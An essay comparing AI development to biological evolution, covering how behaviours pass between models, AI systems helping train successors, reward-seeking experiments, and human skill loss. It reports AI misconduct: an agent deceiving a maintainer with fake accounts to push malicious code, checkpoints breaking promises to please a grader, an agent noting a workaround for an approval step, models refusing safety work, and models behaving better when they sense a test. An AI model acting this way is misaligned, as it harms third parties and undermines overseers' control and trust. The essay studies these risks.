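In most animals, a change in a skin or muscle cell does not pass to the eggs or sperm, a separation that biologists call the Weismann barrier. Likewise, if an instance of an AI model finds a way to deceive a user or steal computing time, the model itself does not change, so later instances don't inherit the discovery, though they may make it again. As long as this barrier holds, selection among instances cannot produce ever better cheats the way selection among cells can in a tumor.

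However, the barrier doesn't make instances trustworthy. Worker ants serve their colonies because colonies with more helpful workers left more descendants over millions of years. An AI instance has no such history, and training may have given it harmful behavior that brings it no evolutionary benefit. Sterility also doesn't limit the damage one instance can do, just as a tumor can kill an animal even though it usually leaves no descendants in the next generation.

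Developers choose models mainly by their test performance, much as the cheat-purging cycle in the bacterial experiment favored cells that competed well. The experiment also suggests that such selection may help groups of people and AI agents work better, but only as a by-product. To select directly for good partnerships, developers would have to decide which models to keep developing partly by how well people did when working with them, including after months of use.

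### How instances can influence later models

The barrier between instances and training has several gaps:

| Route | What can pass through | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of conversations in training | Behavior that appears in the chosen conversations | The developer |
| Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs | Much of the first model's behavior | The developer, though rivals may collect outputs too |
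| Saved memory | Notes and procedures, with no change to the weights | Whoever runs the agent |
| Published weights | The entire model | Nobody, once others have copies |

When a developer trains a new model on conversations with an old one, the new model can inherit some of what the old one's instances did in use, so a harmful behavior can have something like descendants. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the developer is twice as likely to keep a flattering answer for training as any other. Flattering answers then make up 18% of the training data. If each new model flatters as often as its training data does, the share rises to 31% after a second round and 47% after a third.

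This outcome can occur without any instance seeking it, as long as the behavior affects which answers the developer keeps and training on those answers makes the behavior more common. The developer can stop the process by choosing answers differently, provided someone notices what the kept answers have in common.

That may be difficult, because some traits pass through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The lists contained only numbers, so removing mentions of owls could not have prevented this. But the effect generally did not occur when the two models had different starting weights, so it is a greater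 concern among one developer's related models than between models from rival companies.

Distillation can also take a model's behavior beyond its developer's control. A company that pays for access to a rival's model can train its own model on the answers, though the terms of access may forbid this. The new model is an inexact copy, but it may still behave like the rival's model after the rival withdraws its own.

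Saved memory lets an agent pass on behavior without any training. An agent might record that a certain approval step slows it down and that another tool gets around it. Any later instance that reads the note could do the same, even if it runs on a new model. Of all these routes, this is the closest to a body cell altering the germline by itself, because the instance chooses what to write. It is also fairly easy to control, because people can read and delete the notes, whereas a developer cannot withdraw published weights.

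These gaps make AI more like *Volvox aureus* than its relative *Volvox carteri*, whose germ cells separate early. Michod notes that reproductive cells in *Volvox aureus* form late, sometimes from body cells. Late separation leaves more time for changes in the body to reach the next generation. Developers could make this separation earlier in AI by training only on data they had checked and regularly clearing agents' memories, but they would lose useful information about how their models perform.

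### AI systems that help build their successors

Honeybee workers almost never reproduce, but they influence which bees do by feeding the larvae that become queens. Similarly, AI systems increasingly write training code, monitor training runs and help judge the results, all of which can affect what a new model is like.

In September 2026 Anthropic published estimates of how much of this work Claude was doing, reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) and, in more detail, in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and about 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator on more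 than 90%, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

Anthropic obtained these figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouping them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was. Claude was therefore measuring its own contribution, and the two models may share errors. But the rise since February is too large for small rating errors to explain.

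OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

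Monitoring a training run is much closer to the germline than serving a finished model. An agent that watches for faults can affect whether people notice them, even if it has no authority to change the run. OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That is consistent with the figures, but people could find it hard to perform their role well if they approve work they have no time to examine.

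Judging by Anthropic's monitoring figures, people see little of this activity. In August, its systems blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that agents made, or about one in 47,000. They also flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These are the highest-priority cases, so people may still see most of the serious problems. But if an AI system wrongly gives a transcript low priority, a person will probably never read it.

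Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers what could happen if AI eventually developed its successors without people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Bees largely avoid this problem because workers share the queen's interest in a healthy colony, and a colony that raises poor queens dies out. An AI system that helps train its successor has no comparable stake in the result, and the developer may not discover a fault until several later models have it.

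### Models that developers withheld or delayed

People can still stop a model from spreading. By late September 2026, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) described the model as falling short of the company's alignment standards, with reports of more deception and trouble sticking to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

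OpenAI could do this because it alone held the weights, and the decision prevented millions of copies from running for the public. But a model withheld from users can still influence its successors, because the developer can use it for research, train other models on its outputs or reuse the methods that produced it. To end that influence, the developer would have to control all of these uses as well as the release.

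Anthropic has taken a small step toward controlling one of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This gives people time to find faults in the model before it is used to help build another, though 14 days may be too short to find rare faults.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training on large amounts of data) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Unlike OpenAI's decision, it delayed a new model instead of rejecting an existing one. The delay will change the next model only if Anthropic uses the time to improve how it trains or tests the model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must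 Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Together these decisions are good evidence that humans control the germline, at least inside companies that keep their weights private. They are weaker evidence that this control will last, because both companies acted voluntarily and could resume when they chose, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

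### A division that binds only one side

In living things, reproductive specialists usually give something up too. The germ cells of *Volvox carteri* cannot swim, and a honeybee queen cannot found a colony without workers. Michod describes both germ cells and somatic cells as altruists because each gives up what it would need to live and reproduce alone. The reproducers and the cells or workers that support them therefore both lose if either fails.

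People who use AI don't give up any of their own reproduction. They can have children whether or not the AI works well, while the AI depends on people for every new version. This arrangement is more like farming than like the relationship between cells in a body. It limits what an AI system can gain by defecting against people, but it doesn't stop people from using AI against one another or give developers a new reason to protect their users.

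People also have unequal control over AI models. Users affect a model's future through their purchases and feedback, but the company decides what to train and copy. Honeybee workers are usually the queen's daughters, so her reproduction spreads their genes too. A company may earn more money by making more copies of a model, but its users have no similar stake in the copies.

Wider control would require rules that companies could not drop when they became costly. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose requiring human approval for AI replication. This would restrain AI systems, but the approving human could still work for the company that profits from the copies. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. If such rules let an outside authority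 block the training or release of a model, people other than the developer would have some control over the germline.

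## Whether AI misconduct has the same cause as biological cheating

Control over copying, like shared fate and policing, limits how many descendants a cheater can leave. Tumor cells and egg-laying worker insects don't need a motive to cheat. They inherit the behavior from ancestors that left more copies by cheating, so limiting descendants removes the cause of most defection in biology.

An AI agent may deceive people or exceed its instructions for reasons other than reproductive gain. If so, removing that gain might not reduce the misconduct, and developers would need controls that have no counterpart in evolution.

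### Whether a deployed model has interests

Boudry argues that a deployed model has no interest in spreading itself, so its deception serves no interest. In biology, deception means spreading false information in a way that helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whether or not the deceiver intends it. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings are deceptive, but the genes for them become more common if the deception works. When a language model misleads a user, its future spread doesn't depend on whether the user is fooled. Boudry therefore says the model only appears to deceive, and compares this to the apparent romance of a chatbot declaring its love.

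The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, similarly argues that developers choose among parameters, designs and training methods, whereas an animal has to survive as a whole. Drexler adds that an AI product may consist of dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief task and stop. Such a product contains no lasting agent whose survival could be at stake.

Boudry thinks the word "goal" hides this difference. An animal's goals are lasting drives that it carries into every situation, along with an impulse to preserve itself, whereas an AI system's goals are narrow targets that depend on the task. Boudry accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce AI with animal-like drives, but says no existing system has them.

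Séb Krier of Google criticized forecasters at the AI Futures Project for assuming that very capable AI must come as a unified agent with its own drives. They replied that developers routinely talk about models' motivations because this helps predict what the models do. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with its accounts mainly needs that prediction, though the reply doesn't show that models have interests in Boudry's sense.

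Boudry seems right about single instances, but less clearly so about models. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of a model as a lineage, in which people keep the copies that do what people want and discard the others. If every copy takes an action that people don't reward, the lineage dies out. A model that deceived people into keeping it could therefore last longer than an honest one. This could explain why a deceptive model remained in use, but not why it began to deceive.

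The weakest step in Boudry's argument is the claim that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. Most of a language model's behavior comes from training rather than programming, and training can produce traits nobody chose.

### How training spreads traits without reproduction

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's answers can be a person, but it is often a program, such as one that runs tests on computer code. Models do not reproduce during this process, but high-scoring answers become more common at the expense of others.

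Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that Price's equation describes this change. The members of the population are now pairs of prompts and answers. Write *s* for how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and *ω* for the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. If *T* is the average level of the trait, then

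Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

The second term of Price's equation, which covers changes in the trait itself, is zero because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. A trait therefore becomes more common whenever it tends to occur in the answers that training makes more likely, even if the grader does not score it.

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that come with a hint from the user. It follows the hint half the time and otherwise works out its own answer, which is right half the time. The grader rewards only correct answers, and one training step doubles the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one.

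| | Answers that follow the hint, before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct hint | 50% | 57.1% |
| Questions with a wrong hint | 50% | 40% |
| All questions, if 75% of hints are correct | 50% | 52.9% |
| All questions, if 25% of hints are correct | 50% | 44.3% |

The last two rows have the same grader. Whether the model becomes more likely to follow users depends on how often the users in its training were right.

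Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small language model, with hints that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. They then gave the model 512 arithmetic questions with wrong hints and measured how far the hints shifted its answers toward the suggested option. Estimates from the equation closely matched the changes they measured. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so a close match is expected if the estimates are good. The equation can't identify in advance which traits will happen to accompany success, but it gives developers something to measure during training.

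Soubki and colleagues begin their paper with Darwin's remark that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally. This weakens the reassurance Boudry draws from domestication, because a breeder can fully control which animals reproduce and still end up with traits nobody wanted.

### Models that side with the grader

One such trait would be reward-seeking, a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. It is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users want, so a model that serves the grader usually behaves the same as one that serves the user.

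Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by making them conflict. They used checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. For each test they made two copies of a checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Any difference in the code the two copies then wrote showed whose preference had more influence.

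The first tests concerned matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more, on average, than earlier ones did. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training mainly increased the grader's influence, rather than simply making the model more responsive to any documents it learned from.

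Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty with a task the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Earlier checkpoint broke its promise | Later checkpoint broke its promise |
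|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The later checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The documents about a grader that rewarded honesty changed its behavior more. They made it more honest than the earlier checkpoint, but its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader.

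The checkpoint gained no additional copies by breaking the promise, and the test gave it no reward. Training had left it with a disposition that persisted without copies or reward. Højmark and colleagues also found that the disposition could grow when a model learned to cheat. They compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The original shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

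Their method has some support. When they deliberately trained a model to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, the method correctly identified which of these the model served. But the main results come from coding tasks and a single training run. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show on one kind of task but not another, which makes it more like the narrow targets Boudry describes than like an animal's drives.

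*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a smaller replication, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase reward-seeking but doesn't always do so. The two projects used different models and training runs, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

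### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

One explanation is that reward-seeking works on almost every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that if developers spread the same computation over more varied tasks, training will favor strategies that succeed on many of them.

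Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task it covers. A habit that helps with only one kind can gain from 100 rounds if there are ten kinds, but from only ten rounds if there are 100. Reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader checks, could gain from all 1,000 rounds in either case. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model, where reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs.

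But working out what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't explain why reward-seeking would win. Its advantage comes from tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If a grader accepts code that passes its tests but doesn't work, a model that aims to pass the tests scores higher than one that aims to write working code. Better graders would reduce this advantage, but they wouldn't necessarily remove a reward-seeking strategy that had already spread, because it would keep earning high scores by doing whatever they rewarded.

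### The agent that targeted real people

A case from July 2026 shows how these explanations apply outside an experiment designed to test them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

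Some agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. It reports that no real-world harm resulted.

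AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other 79. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of the actions.

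Investigators then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

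An evolved interest in reproduction doesn't explain the attack, which would have brought Mythos 5 no descendants. Nothing suggests the model was trying to copy itself. It was pursuing the task AISI had set. Boudry's account is right on this point, but the fake accounts could have misled the maintainer whether or not the model had anything to gain. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

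An honest mistake doesn't explain the attack well either. A model that attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated should have attacked less often after learning that they were real. The missing safeguards and open internet connection explain how the attack was possible, but not why the agent chose it.

The best explanation is that training had made Mythos 5 more disposed to finish tasks than to respect their limits, and that the model produced justifications to match. This would also explain why Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but milder behavior in models from other companies, which also train models to complete difficult tasks. Reward-seeking in the narrower sense is possible but unproven. Retrieving the data would have satisfied both the assigned task and any grader, so both motives would lead to the same behavior here. To tell the motives apart, researchers would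 need a conflict like the one Højmark and colleagues created.

### Misconduct with no reproductive gain

The instances of Mythos 5 were already sterile, but this did not prevent the attack. If this explanation is right, a shared fate between a model and its users would also do little to prevent misconduct unless developers noticed it and changed the training that produced it.

Biologists can often predict where cheating will occur by asking who would leave more copies by doing it. This correctly predicts that worker insects lay more eggs where nestmates rarely destroy them. The method is harder to apply to AI, where it is better to ask which behavior accompanied success in training. A company that trained an agent on hard tasks without penalizing shortcuts should expect shortcuts, even if the agent could never gain from them. Soubki and colleagues recommend that, throughout training, developers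 track traits the reward doesn't target.

Policing can also change what a model learns. Penalizing a model for lying may make it more honest, or may only teach it where graders check for lies. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker would pass tests of good behavior and still act badly where oversight was absent or flawed. Somewhat similarly, far more honeybee workers lay eggs when their colony loses its queen and policing stops. Natural selection explains this change in the bees, because laying is then a worker's only way to leave descendants. A reward-seeking model could change its behavior when oversight stops even if it gained nothing by doing so.

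Misconduct that begins in training could still lead to evolution later. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that a system could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Selection could then favor whichever copies deceived best. So even if Boudry is right that current models have no interests, their misconduct might allow an AI lineage to acquire interests later.

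### Writing down how a model should behave

Natural selection can only favor worker bees whose ancestors happened to behave in ways that left more copies of their genes. Developers can write down the behavior they want in advance, train a model toward it, and change the text or the training when the result is wrong.

OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it expects more capable models to need judgment in situations that no instruction covers. It is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons for the principles.

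Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is stricter about control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, it puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it could succeed only by getting around the rules. The second rule addresses the kind of choice Mythos 5 made in the AISI test. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

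A written rule affects a model only through training or through instructions that the model follows. If the rules put honesty first but the graders mostly reward finished tasks, the covariance in Price's equation depends on what the graders reward. The rules are still useful in that case because outsiders can compare the model's behavior with a published standard, which they can't do for a honeybee.

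There is some evidence that developers can train broad dispositions directly. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations in areas including health, education and law, each of which put under pressure a desirable trait such as honesty, concern for human welfare or openness to correction. After a small amount of reinforcement learning on these conversations, a model also behaved better in situations outside its training and did better than a comparable model on most of a large set of tests.

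Two outside researchers, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), partly confirmed this in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproducing the main results on a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. After training, the model was also harder to corrupt with prompts telling it to adopt a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models. They suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

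These studies show that training can spread good traits, as well as bad ones, beyond the cases it covers. They don't settle whether the models became more honest or just better at recognizing what honesty graders reward, since both would raise the scores. A more revealing test would apply the contrasting-documents method before and after such training. If the training had worked as intended, a model whose documents described a grader that rewarded lying should still keep its promises.

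Models in realistic tests also behave well much of the time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four advanced models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research, though two of the models often refused to help with safety-relevant work. A refusal is easier to deal with than sabotage because the researcher can see it and give the work to someone else.

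The replays of the July incident are less certain evidence of progress, because newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models could behave like Mythos 5 when they don't detect a test.

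## What the human part of an integrated system could lose

In past transitions, organisms that became parts of a new individual lost abilities they no longer needed and rarely got them back. Fire ant workers have no ovaries, and mitochondria cannot live outside a cell. People who rely on an AI agent could also lose abilities and become less able to manage without it, even if it never deceived anyone. This could happen without any genetic change and without people becoming parts of a new individual.

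### How mitochondria came to depend on the cell

Free-living bacteria, like the ancestor of mitochondria, usually have thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have 37. Thirteen of these carry instructions for proteins, and the other 24 help make those proteins. Even the most gene-rich mitochondria known, in single-celled organisms called jakobids, have only about 100.

A human mitochondrion uses about a thousand kinds of protein, and nearly all of them come from genes in the cell's nucleus. Some of these genes began in the mitochondria. Once copies of them were working in the nucleus, the mitochondria could lose the originals without harm. The nucleus now supplies most of what mitochondria need to copy their DNA, divide and release energy, which gives it considerable control over them.

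Unused genes disappear because natural selection preserves a gene only if losing it harms survival or reproduction. Suppose a bacterium makes a vitamin, and in each generation a mutation disables the gene for it in one cell in a million. If the bacterium lives alone, the mutants die. Inside a host that supplies the vitamin, they do as well as the other cells, so after about 690,000 generations, half of all lineages would have lost the gene. The loss is much faster if making the vitamin slows growth. If mutants grow 0.1% faster because they don't make it, they can go from one in a million to half of the population in about 14,000 generations.

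Reversing the loss is much harder. At first, a single mutation might repair the gene, but later mutations damage it further or delete it, and the bacterium can then live only where something else supplies the vitamin. Hosts can become dependent in the same way. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but an ancestor of monkeys, apes and humans lost this ability tens of millions of years ago, probably because its food contained plenty, and people now get scurvy if their diet contains too little.

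### Which hosts depend most on their partners

*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) collects experiments, covering 106 partnerships, in which researchers removed helpful bacteria from insects, plants, fungi and other hosts. It compares how far the hosts' fitness fell, using measures such as size, survival and number of offspring.

| Bacteria that researchers removed | Average fall in host fitness |
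|---|---|
| Mainly passed from parent to offspring | 52% |
| Mainly acquired from elsewhere | 21% |
| Provide nutrients, passed from parent to offspring | 61% |
| Provide nutrients, acquired from elsewhere | 19% |

Vertical transmission keeps the same two lineages together, so each can adapt to the other's presence. The type of help also affects how much fitness hosts lose without their bacteria. Hosts need nutrients in every generation but need protection from a parasite only when it appears, and they lost more fitness without nutritional bacteria (43%) than without defensive ones (28%).

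These are correlations, so they can't prove that vertical transmission causes dependence. But the difference remained when Fisher and colleagues accounted for how closely the species were related. Among the 54 partnerships with an estimated age, hosts in older ones were not clearly more dependent. Bacteria that passed from parent to offspring also had smaller genomes, as the account of gene loss predicts. The evidence that hosts depend more on bacteria with smaller genomes was much less certain.

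People get AI systems from companies rather than inheriting them, so on average the comparison predicts fairly weak dependence. But the giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* picks up its bacteria from its surroundings in every generation and still cannot live without them, because they feed it. So a partner that supplies something essential every day can become indispensable even if it isn't inherited.

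Dependence can also vary within one type of partnership. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) paired the single-celled host *Paramecium bursaria* with algae that live inside it. In some pairs both partners could live alone, and in others they depended on each other. Similarly, one AI system might make some users dependent on it and leave others able to work without it.

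### Whether the founding lineage keeps control

The partners in the complex cell ended up with unequal control, because the nucleus came from the archaeon's lineage while the bacterium became the mitochondrion. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, with "an essential but subordinate role". Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result. If selection acted on human–AI composites, it would favor the arrangement that left the most descendants, regardless of which partner created the other.

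The model of bacteria and their hosts in *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* suggests why control might go to the partner that coordinates many others. A host does worse when different strains inside it fight, so selection can favor hosts that keep or pass on more closely related bacteria. Those bacteria then cooperate more with the host, which can lead to mutual dependence. In Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, one AI system mediates among many people, so the AI would be in the host's position. If the parallel held, the AI might reduce conflict by making people more alike.

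Rainey's warning applies only if such selection acts on human–AI composites, and none is known to be doing so. Rainey claims only that having created AI would not protect people, and does not predict that AI would take control.

Hochberg is less worried about such a change. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account, he describes it as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed a more complex and stable organization. Mitochondria have also done well by evolutionary standards, because they now live in nearly every plant and animal cell. But people, unlike the bacteria that became mitochondria, have plans that subordination could frustrate, and a stable combined system would do little to make up for that if they wanted to run their own lives.

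### Losing influence without becoming part of a new individual

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry on economic and political grounds. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

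If AI replaced most human work, the second reason would largely disappear and the first would weaken. A strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept strict human oversight could lose business to companies that didn't. People and firms would also invest less in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make AI more likely to take them over.

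This could happen while people grew richer. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If an economy of 100 units grew to 1,000 while consumers' share fell from 70% to 10%, their spending would rise from 70 units to 100, but the other 90% of the economy would respond to someone or something else. If competition from AI companies then made land and energy ten times as expensive, 100 units would buy only as much of them as 10 units had before. People could then struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looked prosperous.

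The argument resembles the account of gene loss. A bacterium keeps a gene while it needs what the gene makes, but can lose it once that need has gone. Similarly, an institution may serve people partly because it needs their work, and can come to serve them less well when it no longer does. Unlike bacteria, people can see the change coming and pass laws against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

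Countries that rely heavily on oil income offer a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Some of them give citizens little say, as we would expect from the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the new income arrives. The comparison is limited because even oil states need human soldiers, officials and engineers. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that incentives would work against people, but their case that people could not resist is weaker.

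### Whether doctors lose skills when they use AI

Colonoscopy provides some direct evidence of skill loss. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025).

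The study covered colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland, counting only procedures done without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months afterward, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

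The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. Nobody assigned doctors or procedures at random, and the patients examined without AI before its introduction may have differed from those examined without it afterward. Seasonal or other changes over time could also have contributed. The study did not show whether the doctors' skills would recover with practice.

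AI might also teach doctors to notice growths they used to miss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for gains as well as losses in a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience. A novice who learns from AI could improve, while an expert who stops practicing the skill could get worse.

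The benefits of using AI are better established than the loss of skill. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that several randomized trials and combined analyses consistently found more adenomas with AI. But many of the extra growths were very small, and nobody has yet shown that finding them reduces cancer deaths. Doctors who used AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, growths whose removal may do nothing to prevent cancer.

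Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, and now find them in 34.4% when they use it and 22.4% when they don't. They would find adenomas in more patients overall than before if they used AI in more than half of procedures. But they would do worse than before whenever the system failed, and they might be less able to notice its mistakes.

This kind of loss differs from the dependence of mitochondria in how quickly it happens and how people could reverse it:

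| Loss | Likely time | What recovery would require |
|---|---|---|
| One person's skill | Months, if the Polish result is right | Practice or retraining |
| A profession's skill | Decades, as trained people retire | Teachers or records that preserve the skill |
| An inherited ability | Thousands of generations | New mutations |

At 25 years per generation, the 14,000 generations in the bacterial example would take people 350,000 years, so evolved dependence on AI is not a practical concern for now. The loss of a profession's skill is more worrying, because it requires no genetic change and could still be hard to reverse. If a profession with 40-year careers stopped training newcomers, about half of its members would have left after 20 years and all of them after 40, leaving no experienced teachers to train new members.

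### Delegating tasks without giving up authority

People already depend on one another for most of what they need. Few city dwellers can grow their own food or set a broken bone, and they live better because farmers and doctors specialize. AI could extend this division of labor. Doctors who spent less time searching medical images might have more time for patients. Losing a skill does little harm if the replacement is better and reliably available.

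People can also depend on a specialist without obeying one. A patient who could never perform an operation can still refuse it. In complex cells, the nucleus usually depends heavily on mitochondria for energy but largely controls how they grow and divide. People could similarly rely on AI for a lot of work and remain in charge, provided they kept control over what AI systems aim for and how new ones are made.

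The comparison with a patient is limited, though, because patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, and other people license and supervise surgeons. If AI systems did both the work and the checking, and no person could judge either, people would still have the right to refuse but little basis for using it. Human authority therefore depends on some people keeping enough skill to judge the results, even if most don't.

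### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about where delegation should stop. In a lecture at Harvard the month before, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a shared belief in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society, and urged the audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball thinks people in the industry believe this because it seems inevitable to them, even if they don't think it would be good.

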